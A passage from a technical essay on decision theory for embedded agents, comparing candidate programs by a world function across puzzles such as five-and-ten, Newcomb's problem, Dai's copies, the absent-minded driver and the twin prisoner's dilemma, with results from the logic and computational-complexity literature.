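The agent searches until its time runs out and then returns its default. If the default is 1, "return 2" is the best candidate by this W. The theory can prove this from a record of the agent's run, but every such proof is too long for the agent to have found. An agent with no time limit would search forever, and W would have no values.

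In this case, knowing its own decision can again lead the agent to a contradiction. A proof of agent() = 1 would show that "return 2" is best, so the agent would return 2 and make the proof wrong. The agent is in the same position as one with the diagonal rule, even though its program doesn't include that rule.

The failure costs nothing here, since the real world pays 0 whatever the agent does. It can cost something in a world that rewards agreement. Suppose the world calls agent() twice, pays the common output if the two calls agree, and pays 0 if they don't. The possible outputs are 5 and 10. With both calls replaced, W(x) = out(x), and "return 10" is best. With only one replaced, W(x) is out(x) if out(x) = agent() and 0 otherwise. Give the agent a halting oracle, and let it ask whether S5 has a proof before it asks about 10:

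1. If S5 is provable, the agent returns 5.
2. Then W("return 5") = 5, and W("return 10") = 0 because 10 doesn't match agent().
3. So "return 5" is best, and S5 is true.
4. The theory can carry out steps 1 to 3 itself, so it proves "if S5 is provable then S5". By Löb's theorem it proves S5.

The agent takes the five and gets 5, when 10 was available. An agent that asked about 10 first would have got 10 by the same reasoning. The self-fulfilling proof recurs even though the agent compares candidate programs and its theory is sound. S5 is true of W, but W is badly constructed.

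The older method has an advantage here. Soares and Fallenstein note that searching for implications about agent() doesn't require locating the agent in its environment, because a proof of what follows from agent() = a covers every place where the output matters. The agent that uses W can safely know its own decision only after someone, or some part of the agent, has located it in the environment.

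### Consistency, self-knowledge and the best value

An agent can have a consistent theory, be able to know its own action, or get the best value, and it can have some of these properties without the others. They are easy to confuse because the newer agent has all three in the five-and-ten problem.

An agent doesn't need to know its own decision to succeed. With the diagonal rule, it gets the full 1,000,000 in Newcomb's problem even though it can't prove what it will decide. Knowing its decision isn't enough for success either. When the predictor runs agent2() and x replaces only the visible call to agent(), the agent takes both boxes. It would do the same if it learned beforehand that agent() = 2, because "return 2" is still better by 1,000. This agent gets only 1,000, even though its theory is sound and it can know its decision without contradiction.

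Even a correct W doesn't guarantee the best value, because its values may be true but unprovable. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* describes a world that can show this. Action 1 pays 10 if Peano arithmetic is consistent and 0 if it isn't. Action 2 pays 5. The agent in the example takes action 1 if Peano arithmetic proves "if agent() = 1 then world() = 10", and otherwise takes action 2. Since Peano arithmetic is consistent, one would expect action 1 to pay 10. But Peano arithmetic proves "if agent() = 1 then world() = 0", by an argument that runs roughly as follows:

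1. Suppose agent() = 1 and world() isn't 0. By the text of world(), Peano arithmetic is consistent.
2. The agent returns 1 only if its search succeeds, so Peano arithmetic proves "if agent() = 1 then world() = 10".
3. Peano arithmetic can verify that the search succeeds, so it also proves agent() = 1, and therefore world() = 10.
4. By the text of world(), that amounts to a proof that Peano arithmetic is consistent. By Gödel's theorem, Peano arithmetic is then inconsistent, which contradicts step 1.

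The agent takes action 2 and gets 5. The post objects to step 2, which reasons backwards from the action to the proof search that caused it. When statisticians reason causally with a Bayesian network, a diagram of how variables depend on one another, they cut the links from a variable to its causes before changing its value. The post concludes that logic has no good counterpart to this operation yet. Limiting the length of the agent's search to n doesn't help much, because the misleading implication has a proof whose length grows only with the logarithm of n, while any proof that action 1 yields 10 is too long for the agent to find.

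Rewriting this world as W removes the backwards step. The program "return 1" contains no proof search, so we can't infer from its output what Peano arithmetic proves. W("return 1") is 10, so a sound theory can't prove that it is 0. But Peano arithmetic can't prove that it is 10 either, since that would again prove its own consistency. An agent that uses Peano arithmetic therefore never proves which candidate is best. If its fallback is action 2, it gets 5, the same as the older agent. Adding the consistency of Peano arithmetic as an axiom solves the problem for both agents, because each can then prove that action 1 yields 10.

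## Which candidate programs can be searched, and who does the searching

In the world that pays 10 if Peano arithmetic is consistent, one of two candidates is best, but an agent that relies on Peano arithmetic can't prove which. So a best program can exist even if the agent can't find it. Whether a best program exists and whether a search can find it both depend on which programs the set C contains.

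A slight variant of the earlier world without a best program illustrates most of the cases. Let W(x) = 1 − 1/n if x returns a positive whole number n, and W(x) = 0 if x returns anything else, so W(x) increases with n.

### From a short list to all programs

Suppose C contains the hundred programs "return 1" to "return 100". A finite list of values always has a largest member, so C has a best program, which here is "return 100". The agent can find it by running the world program once with each candidate, because every run ends.

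The older method needs a halting oracle even when the list of policies is short. With two policies and three outcomes, there are at most six possible theorems to look for, but a search for a proof that doesn't exist never ends, so the method needs the oracle to determine that a theorem has no proof. Soares and Fallenstein accept this because they mean the method as a definition of choosing the best policy, not as a practical algorithm.

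Constant programs are an odd kind of agent, and Soares and Fallenstein wonder whether a rock with the word "Low" written on it counts as an agent at all. The comparison doesn't depend on the answer, because W has a value for anything that can run in the agent's place, but we would usually want to include programs that compute something.

So let C contain every program of at most l bits, with each program stopped after t steps and given a default output if it hasn't finished. There are 2^(l+1) − 1 strings of at most l bits, so C is still finite and a best program still exists. In the world above, the best program is whichever one produces the largest number within these limits. The search will end, but it may take far too long. There are more than 10^30 programs of at most 100 bits, and a machine testing a billion of them per second would need about 80 trillion years.

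Now drop the time limit and keep the limit on length. A best program still exists: the one that returns the largest number, among those that halt. But no method can find it for every l. If there were such a method, we could use it as follows:

1. Take any program p, and write a program q that runs p, counts its steps and returns the count.
2. Use the method to find the best program that is no longer than q. Run it, and call its output N.
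3. If p halts, q returns the number of steps p took, which can't be more than N.
4. Run p for N steps. If it hasn't halted by then, it never will.

This would tell us of any program whether it halts, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that.

If we also remove the limit on length, C contains all programs. Some of them never halt, and the world program never finishes without their output, so W has no value for them. We could set W(x) = 0 in these cases, but then no program computes W. The candidate "run p, then return 2" scores 1/2 if p halts and 0 if it doesn't, so an algorithm for W would again solve the halting problem. C also no longer has a best candidate, because if x returns n, "run x and add 1" scores higher.

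An agent can sometimes find the best program even when W is uncomputable. In the five-and-ten problem, the proof by cases still works if every program that never halts, or that returns something other than 5 or 10, scores 0. The agent doesn't need to know which programs those are.

When there is no best program, the agent can choose one that no candidate beats by more than, say, 0.001. "Return 1000" qualifies in the world above, since it scores 0.999. Some candidate always qualifies if utility has an upper limit. If the output n had a utility of n, no candidate would qualify.

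Fallenstein remarks that realistic agents usually won't find the optimal action, much less prove that it is optimal. An agent with a fallback option needs only a proof that another option does better. If it compares W(x) with W(fallback), spurious implications can't mislead it, and it can ignore all the other candidates.

### When the search reaches the searching program

The agent is itself a program, so a set that contains all programs contains the agent. A short list may contain it too. Here is an agent for the five-and-ten problem that evaluates candidates by running them:

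```
def agent():
    best = "return 5"
    for x in ["return 5", "return 10", own_code]:
        if W(x) > W(best):
            best = x
    return out(best)
```

The first two candidates score 5 and 10. To score the third, W runs agent(), which starts the loop from the top, reaches the third candidate and runs agent() again, so no call ever returns. If we delete own_code from the list, the agent returns 10. Two agents that simulate each other can get stuck in a similar recursion.

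The agent can prove things about its own program instead of running it. No program scores more than 10 in this world, so W(agent) ≤ 10 whatever agent() returns, even if agent() never halts. "Return 10" is therefore best. The agent can return 10 without first working out its own output, and its program then scores 10 as well.

This proof works because another candidate already has the highest possible score. If none does, the agent's decision can affect which candidate is best. Suppose there is also a twenty-dollar bill, which the agent gets by returning 20, but C contains only "return 5", "return 10" and the agent itself. Suppose also that the agent has a halting oracle and asks whether "some best candidate returns 10" has a proof before it asks about 20. If the sentence has a proof, the agent returns 10, its own program scores 10, and no candidate scores more, so the sentence is true. As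 in the world that rewards agreement, Löb's theorem then makes the sentence provable, and the agent gets 10. If it had asked about 20 first, it would have got 20 by the same reasoning, with its own program as the best candidate. The order of the questions matters even though the theory is sound and W has no errors, because the agent's score depends on what it proves. Adding "return 20" to C solves the problem, because that program scores 20 whatever the agent does. The sentence about 10 is then false, so a sound theory can't prove it.

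A time limit also stops the endless loop. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* uses one to make a finite version of AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealized learning agent, which would need unlimited computing power. The finite version considers programs of at most l bits that take at most t steps per cycle of observing and acting. In each cycle it runs all 2^l of them and selects the one with the best output. It is meant to outperform every program within these limits, but it exceeds the time limit itself, since one cycle can take about 2^l × t steps, or about a million times t when l = 20.

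If such a searcher is on its own list, the time limit cuts off its nested run, and it gives itself the score of the default output. In the five-and-ten problem with a default of 5, the agent would score itself at 5, then return 10 and get 10. The mistake does no harm because "return 10" is also on the list. But if the world also allowed the agent only t steps, 5 would be the correct score, and the agent would have done better to return 10 without searching.

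The simplest solution is to leave the searching program out of C. The agent loses nothing by doing this if utility depends only on outputs and C has a constant program for every output the agent could return. If utility also depends on the code or its running time, the agent's own program could be better than all the others, and the search would miss it.

### Installing a program and imitating one

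A designer who compares programs from outside the world is not herself one of the candidates, and the time she takes doesn't affect the score. The program she installs doesn't need to search or know what W is, so in the five-and-ten problem "return 10" is good enough.

An agent that searches for the best program and then impersonates it must do both with the time and memory available to it in the world. It also needs a description of the world. Demski and Garrabrant point out that an embedded agent is smaller than its environment, so it can't store an accurate and detailed model of it. The agent therefore has only an approximation of W, and the best program according to that approximation may not be the best in the world.

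The designer and the agent can also disagree when neither is short of time or memory. Soares and Fallenstein describe a wealthy trading agent and a researcher who can predict it from its source code. The researcher has a virus that would cost each of them at least $150 million. Only a $100 million payment from the agent can stop it, and the researcher releases it only when confident that the agent will pay. A program that pays therefore loses $100 million, and a program that refuses loses nothing, because the researcher never releases the virus. A designer who follows causal decision theory builds the program that refuses. But an agent that follows the same theory and already faces the virus pays, because $100 million is less than $150 million. An agent that ranks candidate programs compares them as the designer does, as long as its W includes the researcher's prediction.

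### The best program up to a given length

Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, define intelligence by the designer's choice. They start from the usual picture of an agent that exchanges actions and observations with a separate environment, and remove the separation in two stages. In the first stage, the agent's code and memory become part of the environment, which can read and overwrite them, but an imaginary outside device still computes the agent's decisions. In the second stage, the environment does this computing as well. Actions and observations then no longer need separate symbols, because both are changes to the part of the world where the agent is stored. With slightly simplified notation, the definition is:

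π* = argmax V(π₁), over all π₁ in Π^l

V(π₁…πₜ₋₁) = Σ ρ(πₜ | π₁…πₜ₋₁) × [γₜ u(π₁…πₜ) + V(π₁…πₜ)], summed over all πₜ in Π

- π₁ is the program that the designers install, and πₜ is what the environment has turned it into by step t.
- Π is the set of all programs, and Π^l is the set of those with at most l bits.
- ρ is the environment. ρ(πₜ | π₁…πₜ₋₁) is the probability that the agent's next state is πₜ, given all its earlier states.
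- u is the utility of the history so far, a number from 0 to 1.
- γₜ is the weight of step t. The weights of all steps add up to 1, so V is never more than 1.
- V is the expected total of the weighted utilities still to come.
- π* is the starting program with the highest V.

For example, let the utility be 1 at each step while the agent is intact and 0 once it is destroyed, and let the steps after the first have weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. A program that survives each step with probability 0.9 has V = 0.9/2 + 0.81/4 + 0.729/8 + …, or about 0.82. If the probability is 0.5, V is 1/3.

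Orseau and Ring's example uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. The agent starts as a square of cells that contains a "heart", and the utility is 1 while the heart keeps its pattern. Gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid, can come from outside and destroy the heart. The best starting program is the arrangement of cells that keeps the heart intact for the longest expected time. To survive, the agent may have to learn about its surroundings and react to them, though the boundary between agent and environment may soon blur.

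The limit l is needed because nothing is known about the environment at the start, so without it the optimal program might be infinitely long. Orseau and Ring interpret l as the number of bits the programmers are willing to write. The limit applies only to π₁, and the agent may grow longer later. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) adds that a finite environment wouldn't need the limit.

A best program exists because Π^l is finite and every V has a value. Even a program that never halts produces a history with a utility, because the environment runs each program step by step. The definition doesn't need a time limit, because the environment determines how much computation the agent gets.

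The definition of the best program contains no instructions for the agent. The functions u and γ determine which program is best, but the program needn't contain them. Orseau and Ring write that only those who set π₁, such as the programmers, exercise genuine choice, because the environment computes everything the agent does afterwards. They add that the programmers are part of the environment too, so nobody chooses from outside it.

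They also point out that an embedded agent affects its environment just by computing, so when it calculates the consequences of its actions, it has to account for that calculation too. Their definition avoids this problem by giving each program a value and selecting the program with the highest value. The best program deals with self-reference only as far as that is useful in its environment.

Self-reference can return when the installed program reasons about its own future. *New paper* (2014), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, summarizes work by Fallenstein and Soares on agents that modify themselves and treat their future versions as an ordinary part of the environment. In their logical model, a naive design can let such an agent put off an important task forever, because each version expects a later one to do it.

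The definition also gives the designer no method for finding π*. Orseau and Ring say that an earlier version, which had explicit limits on time and memory, is uncomputable although its solution is a computable agent. The final definition's solution is also computable, but only in the trivial sense that it is a program, like every other member of Π^l. Among programs of a given length, the one that returns the largest number is computable in the same sense, but no general method finds it.

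In 1995, *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* by Russell and Subramanian applied the same maximization to limited hardware. They call an agent bounded-optimal if its program has the highest expected utility of all the programs its machine can run. They rank programs because designers control programs, not individual actions, and because the ideal sequence of actions may be one that no program can produce in time. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold 2^67,108,864 programs, and at least one of them has the best expected results in tournament chess, even though none can play perfectly within the time allowed. In simpler settings, Russell and Subramanian could identify the best program. Suppose a machine can use three decision rules, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and yield expected rewards of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. With a deadline of 6 seconds, the best program runs only the 5-second rule,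 and with 8 seconds it runs the 7-second rule. Unlike Orseau and Ring's agent, these agents are separate from their environment, which can't alter their code or destroy them.

### The unknown environment

Finding π* requires ρ, which Orseau and Ring admit "we greatly lack insight into". They suggest using a broad mixture of possible environments, weighted by whatever we know about the real one. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* calls the framework elegant but objects that it provides no way to work out ρ, because it assumes nothing about what the agent observes. It concludes that the framework can't be the basis of a solution for embedded agents. This is a fair objection to using the definition as a method for finding π*. The definition can still serve as a standard for comparing programs, which only requires that ρ exist, just as comparing them with the world function requires a world program.

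*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) also has the environment compute the agent, but focuses on how to characterize the agent's capabilities. Its environment can simulate any algorithm, including the agent. The paper characterizes the agent's capabilities by the complexity of its input-output behaviour, written as a string of symbols. This complexity is the length of the shortest program that produces the string and halts when run by the environment. No algorithm can compute it for every string, because a shorter program that hasn't halted yet might still halt with the right output.

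Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, study an agent that chooses its own actions. They focus on a variant of AIXI that treats its actions and observations as one sequence drawn from a single universal probability distribution, so it predicts its own behaviour in the same way as the rest of the world. Critics have long claimed that AIXI fails as a model of an embedded agent, and Wyeth and Hutter state several of these failures precisely and prove that they occur. They can do so because AIXI has a rule for choosing actions, whereas Orseau and Ring leave that rule unspecified.

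## Programs, policies and actions: when it matters which of them is chosen

An agent that impersonates the best candidate program keeps its own code. It may or may not earn as much as that program would, depending on what the world responds to.

The notation out(x, i) means the output of program x on input i. Two programs have the same policy if they return the same output on every input. A world is output-dependent if W(x) = W(y) whenever x and y have the same policy. Otherwise it is code-dependent, meaning that at least two programs with the same policy get different utilities. Newcomb's problem and the five-and-ten problem are output-dependent because their world functions use only the program's output. A world that subtracts utility for computing time is code-dependent.

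### Why copying the outputs can be enough

Suppose that W is correct and output-dependent, that x* is a best candidate, and that the agent returns out(x*, i) on every input i.

1. The agent and x* have the same policy.
2. W is output-dependent, so W(agent) = W(x*).
3. Putting the agent's own program into W restores the real world, so world() = W(agent).
4. Therefore world() = W(x*).

The agent gets exactly what the best candidate would have got. Its program can be much longer and slower than x* and doesn't have to be in C. The world has to be output-dependent for this argument to hold, but the agent doesn't have to prove that it is.

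Output-dependence also simplifies the search. All programs with the policy f get the same utility, so we can call it V(f) and compare policies instead of programs. With k actions and m inputs there are k^m policies. An agent with two actions and three inputs has only 8 policies to compare, however many programs C contains. But the number grows quickly with the number of inputs. If the same agent's input is a string of 20 bits, there are 1,048,576 inputs and 2^1,048,576 policies.

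When the program takes no inputs, a policy is a single action, and V(a) is the utility of any program that returns a. The agent then chooses among actions, as in the older method, but it still gets their values from W rather than from action-to-outcome implications.

### Two copies that must choose differently

When a program has inputs, choosing the best action for each input separately can fail. In 2010, Wei Dai found an example in which the original version of his updateless decision theory fails. An agent learns that someone has copied it and numbered the copies 1 and 2. Each copy knows its own number and chooses A or B without communicating. Each gets $10 if their choices differ and nothing if they match.

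Dai's original theory takes the input it has received and works out what would follow from each output. For copy 1 there are two possibilities:

- If returning A implies that copy 2 also returns A, then by symmetry B implies B. Both options pay nothing.
- If returning A implies that copy 2 returns B, then by symmetry B implies A. Both options pay $10, so copy 1 might as well return A. But copy 2 reasons in the same way and also returns A, so they get nothing.

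Dai's revised theory sets the input aside, finds the best policy, and only then looks up the action for its input.

| Policy | Output on input 1 | Output on input 2 | Payment to each copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA | A | A | $0 |
| AB | A | B | $10 |
| BA | B | A | $10 |
| BB | B | B | $0 |

AB and BA tie, but both copies run the same program, so they break the tie the same way. If the program picks the tied policy that comes first in the list, AB, then copy 1 returns A, copy 2 returns B, and each gets $10.

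McAllister (2011) writes both versions as formulas in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*. In these formulas, M is the "mathematical intuition" that Dai left unspecified, which assigns probabilities to the possible execution histories E of the world programs. U(E) is the utility of a history.

- Original version: on input X, return the output Y that maximizes Σ M(X, Y, E) U(E).
- Revised version: find the policy f that maximizes Σ M(f, E) U(E), then return f(X).

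The revised agent can calculate f once and keep it, because only the last step uses the input. If M assigns probability 1 to the history that the world program produces when f runs in it, the second sum equals V(f), and the revised theory maximizes the world function.

The original version can also succeed if M includes the right assumption for each input: on input 1, that the other copy returns B, and on input 2, that the other copy returns A. Copy 1 then returns A and copy 2 returns B, but whoever supplied these assumptions had already chosen the policy.

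Because of the tie, an agent that searches for proofs about W can fail. It might look for a proof that some best program returns a on the input it has received. Such a proof exists for A on both inputs, since AB returns A on input 1 and BA returns A on input 2. An agent that finds these two proofs first returns A both times and gets nothing. The argument for impersonation relies on x* being the same for all inputs, so the agent has to settle on one best program before it uses its input.

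Choosing each action separately can also fail when there is no tie. Suppose an experimenter tells each of two copies of an agent which of two buttons to press, and the instructions may differ. Each copy wins $500 if both obey, $100 if only one obeys, and nothing otherwise. Obeying is the single best policy. But an agent that considers only what to do when told "press 1" can't prove that pressing 1 yields $500, because the payment also depends on what its copy does when told "press 2".

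Policies matter even for an agent without copies. Soares and Fallenstein describe a trading agent that sees a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher knows whether there is a scandal and can predict the agent. The researcher asks the agent for $100 million in exactly two cases: there is no scandal and the agent would pay, or there is a scandal and the agent would refuse. The message explains this rule. On receiving it, an agent may reason that paying would be evidence of no scandal and a loss of only $100 million, whereas refusing would be evidence of a $150 million loss. It therefore pays. The expected losses of the two policies are:

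- Pay: 0.996 × 100 + 0.004 × 150 = $100.2 million
- Refuse: 0.996 × 0 + 0.004 × 150 = $0.6 million

Neither policy makes the scandal less likely. A policy of paying only means that the agent receives the message when there is no scandal. Soares and Fallenstein argue that an agent that chooses policies can always imitate one that acts on its observations, since acting on observations is itself a policy, but the reverse isn't true.

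### The absent-minded driver

Unlike Dai's copies, which have different inputs, the driver in Piccione and Rubinstein's *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (1997) has the same input twice. He has to leave the highway at the second exit to get home, which is worth 4. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0, and if he passes both he spends the night at a motel, worth 1. The intersections look alike, and he can't remember whether he has already passed one.

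The driver's program therefore runs at each intersection without knowing which one it is. "Return exit" gets 0 and "return continue" gets 1. A program that tosses a coin can do better, so let C include programs that use independent random numbers, and let W be the expected utility. A policy is now a probability p of continuing:

W(p) = (1 − p) × 0 + p(1 − p) × 4 + p² × 1 = 4p − 3p²

A fair coin gives 1.25. The maximum is at p = 2/3, where the expected utility is 4/3.

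Random choice helps because the same input can occur more than once in a single history, a condition that Piccione and Rubinstein call absentmindedness. They prove that without absentmindedness, some deterministic plan is always at least as good as any random one. Dai's copies don't need to choose randomly because their different numbers let a deterministic program give each a different output. Without the numbers, any deterministic program would return the same output for both copies and earn nothing. Flipping a fair coin for each copy would make their outputs differ half the time, earning each an expected $5.

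Now suppose that the driver has planned to continue with probability 2/3 and reconsiders when he reaches an intersection. He always reaches the first one and reaches the second with probability 2/3, so he gives the first a probability of 1/(1 + 2/3) = 0.6. If he can pick a new p for this intersection and any later one, he expects

0.6 × (4p − 3p²) + 0.4 × (4 − 3p).

This is highest at p = 1/3, so he wants to abandon his plan, even though his preferences haven't changed and he knew all along that he would reach an intersection. If he switches to 1/3, his probability of being at the first intersection rises to 0.75, and the best p becomes 1/2. Further revisions settle at p = 4/9, which is worth only 32/27, or about 1.19.

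The calculation is wrong because it holds the 0.4 fixed while p varies. The driver reaches the second intersection only if he continued at the first, and the same program makes both decisions. Piccione and Rubinstein note that in Leonard Savage's theory of decision a state of the world doesn't depend on the act, so "being at the second intersection" isn't a proper state. W doesn't have this problem, because it runs each candidate from the start of the trip.

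The driver can also keep his beliefs but assume that he continues with probability 2/3 at the other intersection, whatever he does at this one. Exiting then yields 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. Continuing also yields 0.6 × (1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1) + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6, so he has no reason to leave the plan. Piccione and Rubinstein prove that every best plan passes this test, but some bad plans pass it too. Suppose an agent chooses left or right twice, forgetting the first choice before the second, and gets 2 for two rights, 1 for two lefts and 0 otherwise. Two lefts pass the test because changing either choice alone lowers the payoff from 1 to 0.

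*The Absent-Minded Driver* (1997), a reply to the original analysis, calls it questionable. It accepts that the considerations differ between planning and acting but finds no paradox or inconsistency. Piccione and Rubinstein answered in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997) that they had meant to expose major weaknesses in the usual model of such problems. In their first paper, they had accepted that the driver should commit to the best plan but left open how to resolve the paradox. An agent that ranks programs by W follows the best plan without having to settle this dispute, because it never uses a belief about which intersection it has reached.

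### How hard the best policy is to find

The driver's W is quadratic, but each further run of the program can add another factor. Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023) study the general problem in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, partly because people may run the same source code in many places that don't share information. Expected utility is always a polynomial in the policy's probabilities, and they show that every polynomial arises from some problem of this kind.

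Finding the best policy can be very hard. Deciding whether any policy reaches a given expected utility is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in polynomial time. This holds even if the program has only one possible input and no history is longer than three moves. Polynomial-time methods do exist for an agent that never forgets anything.

Tewolde and colleagues also compare best policies with policies that pass weaker tests. In their example, a program chooses L, C or R on one input and X or Y on another, and its expected utility is 5·l·r·x + r·y, where the lowercase letters are the probabilities of the actions. A policy passes the causal test if the agent could not gain by deviating in a single run, and the evidential test if it could not gain by changing its behaviour in every run with the same input.

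| Policy | Expected utility | Causal test | Evidential test |
|---|---|---|---|
| C, then X | 0 | passes | fails |
| R, then Y | 1 | passes | passes |
| L or R with probability 1/2 each, then X | 5/4 | passes | passes |

The first policy passes the causal test because the payoff of 5 requires both an L and an R, which a single deviation can't provide. The second passes both tests because improving on it would require changing its behaviour on both inputs together. Every best policy passes both tests, so an agent that uses either test won't reject a best policy, but it may accept a worse one.

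The weaker tests are easier to satisfy. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Imperfect-Recall Games*, show that a policy that approximately passes either test can be found in polynomial time if the tolerance isn't too small and, for the evidential test, the number of actions per input is bounded. By contrast, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, report that the best value is hard to determine even within a fixed margin of error. They also ran algorithms on 61 test problems. Gurobi, a commercial solver that guarantees the best policy if it finishes, failed on all but tiny cases. Regret matching, a family of methods that researchers had used mainly for two-player games such as poker, found policies that pass the causal test, often orders of magnitude faster than standard gradient methods. These policies were at least as good as those from the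 gradient methods, but they aren't guaranteed to be the best.

### Worlds that respond to the code

In a code-dependent world, choosing the best policy may not be enough to get the best payoff. Suppose the actions are "five" and "ten", and the world pays 100 if the program's code sorts their names alphabetically and returns the first, and 0 otherwise. The best candidate is the sorting program, which returns "five". An agent that discovers this by searching for proofs also returns "five", but gets 0 because it didn't choose alphabetically. Line 2 of the argument for impersonation fails here. A designer who installed the sorting program would get the 100.

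For any program a, one can build a world where a program scores 0 if its text is the same as a's and 1 otherwise. In that world, a does worse than every program with a different text, however well it reasons, so no program is best in every world. A bad result in some world therefore doesn't show that a program chooses badly.

### Attempts to define a fair problem

Comparing agents by their results requires problems in which the results reflect the agents' choices. Under a narrow definition, a problem is fair if the payoff depends only on the actions an agent actually takes. This excludes the alphabetical world, but it also excludes the problem of the researcher with the computer virus. In that problem, an agent that would refuse to pay never receives the demand, so its payoff depends on what it would have done.

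Eliezer Yudkowsky called problems of the narrow kind action-determined and defended a wider class, which he called decision-determined. In this wider class, the payoff may depend on what the agent would decide in different situations, including ones that never arise, but not on how it decides. This is close to output-dependence. Newcomb's problem, Dai's two copies and the absent-minded driver are all decision-determined.

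Even a world that depends only on a program's output can be designed so that a particular program does badly. Suppose a is any program that returns 1 or 2, and the world W contains a's text and gives a program x a score of 1 if out(x) ≠ out(a) and 0 otherwise. W uses only the output of x, yet a scores 0 whatever it returns, while one of the two programs "return 1" and "return 2" scores 1. The argument for impersonation is still valid, but a can't meet the argument's assumption, because the best candidate is by definition one whose output differs from a's.

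If x also replaces the fixed copy of a, every program gets 0 and a is no worse off than the others. So an output-dependent problem is fair to an agent only if no reference to that agent remains after the substitution. The same problem can therefore be fair to one agent and unfair to another. No algorithm can check this condition in every case, because no algorithm can always tell whether two programs have the same outputs.

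The restriction to output-dependent worlds excludes many ordinary situations. Soares and Fallenstein mention an agent that might overheat, where some actions take more computation than others. Suppose the five-and-ten problem subtracts 0.001 for each step of computation. "Return 10" takes one step and gets 9.999. An agent that needs 4,000 steps to find and copy this program gets 6. If it needs 6,000 steps, it gets 4, which is less than the 4.999 it would have got by returning 5 at once. When the penalty for computation is separate from the payoff, as it is here, impersonation scores lower than the best candidate by exactly the penalty for the extra steps of the search.

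This world is output-dependent if the number of steps counts as part of the output, but then the agent can't copy the best candidate's output, because its own search takes longer. Counting the program's whole text as output would make every world output-dependent, but each policy would then belong to only one program, so the search would be no simpler.

Every physical agent uses resources to compute, and in Orseau and Ring's Game of Life example the agent's survival depends on the arrangement of its cells. A world is also code-dependent if it contains a predictor that can prove things only about some programs. Excluding all code-dependent worlds makes impersonation reliable, but it leaves out much of what makes an agent embedded.

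### Choosing for oneself and choosing for any agent

So far the agent has been looking for its own best policy. *A different angle on UDT*, a forum post, starts from a more general task: given descriptions of an environment and of any agent in it, find the best policy available to that agent, whatever algorithm it runs. The post defines a function, GlobalUDT(E, A), for this purpose. It searches from the best outcome downwards and returns the first policy s for which Peano arithmetic proves "if A() = s then E() = o", where o is the outcome under consideration. The local version is an agent that applies this function to the world and to its own code:

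UDT = GlobalUDT(U, UDT)

Here U describes the world, and quining lets the agent's definition include its own code. The local version always finds its own best policy, but the global version can fail for other agents. For example, it recommends Med to the program that always returns Low, even though High is worth 3, Med 2 and Low 1.

The post attributes the success of the local version to a gap in what Peano arithmetic can prove. Predicting the local agent requires knowing that Peano arithmetic is consistent. Peano arithmetic can't prove this, but ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, can. A global version that uses ZFC would therefore give bad advice to a local agent that uses Peano arithmetic.

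According to the post, a satisfactory theory should identify High as the best policy available to the program that always returns Low. Its author doubts that this is possible, or even meaningful, without a better account of what an agent is. The world function gives this answer, since W("return High") = 3 and W("return Low") = 1. But these values describe what different programs would get in the same place, not what would happen if "return Low" returned High.

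A commenter on the post considers an environment in which the program that returns Low occurs twice, once as the agent and once under another name. Changing only the agent's output to High yields 3, and changing both outputs yields 1. Changing only the other output leads to a case for which the environment defines no payoff. The commenter argues that none of these answers is objectively correct, because each assumes a different view of what the agent "could" have changed. The commenter says the same about whether a causal decision theorist should cooperate with an exact copy in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. A world function has the same three versions, depending on which occurrences x replaces.

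## Copies, and which program in the world is the agent

Philosophers call the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy the twin prisoner's dilemma. Each player cooperates or defects, and this world program returns the first player's payoff:

```
def world():
    mine = agent()
    twins = agent()
    if mine == "cooperate":
        return 10 if twins == "cooperate" else -20
    return 20 if twins == "cooperate" else -5
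```

Both calls run the same program, so the real payoff is either 10 or −5. To build a world function W(x), one can replace the first call, the second call or both with x. If one call remains, W(x) depends on what agent() returns, which the agent hasn't decided yet.

| Calls that x replaces | Output of the remaining call | W("return cooperate") | W("return defect") |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | cooperate | 10 | 20 |
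| First | defect | −20 | −5 |
| Second | cooperate | 10 | −20 |
| Second | defect | 20 | −5 |
| Both | none | 10 | −5 |

If x replaces only the first call, defecting is better by 10 or by 15, whatever the twin does. The agent can prove this by cases, so it defects. Its twin defects too, and the payoff is −5. If x replaces both calls, cooperating yields 10 and defecting yields −5, so the agent cooperates and gets 10. If x replaces only the second call, the agent also cooperates, but its reasoning is odd. It works out what it would like its twin to do and then does that itself.

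We can't tell from the real payoff which function is right, as in Nesov's variant of Newcomb's problem, where the predictor runs agent2(). Choosing which occurrences count as the agent settles the answer before the agent compares any programs.

Causal decision theory replaces only the first call, because the agent's action has no physical effect on its twin. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares defend replacing both. Their functional decision theory treats an agent as one instance of a decision algorithm. The agent asks what would happen if every instance of the algorithm returned something else. They hold that the instances agree for logical reasons, without one causing another's output.

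An agent might also be unsure which of the two calls it is. Suppose it gives each a probability of 1/2 and wants world() to return as much as possible in either case. If it expects the other call to cooperate, cooperating lowers the return by 10 if it is the first player and raises it by 30 if it is the second, an average gain of 10. If it expects the other call to defect, the average gain is 5. It therefore cooperates, even though it considers the effects of only one call at a time. This works only if both players care about the first player's payoff. If each cares about its own, defecting is better in both positions. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) examines more generally whether a causal agent can change its beliefs about which observer it is to justify the policy that is best in advance.

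### Searching for the agent's calls

In the twin's world program, both players carry the agent's name. The agent that gRR proposed to Nesov in 2012 has to find its copies when they may have other names. It works as follows:

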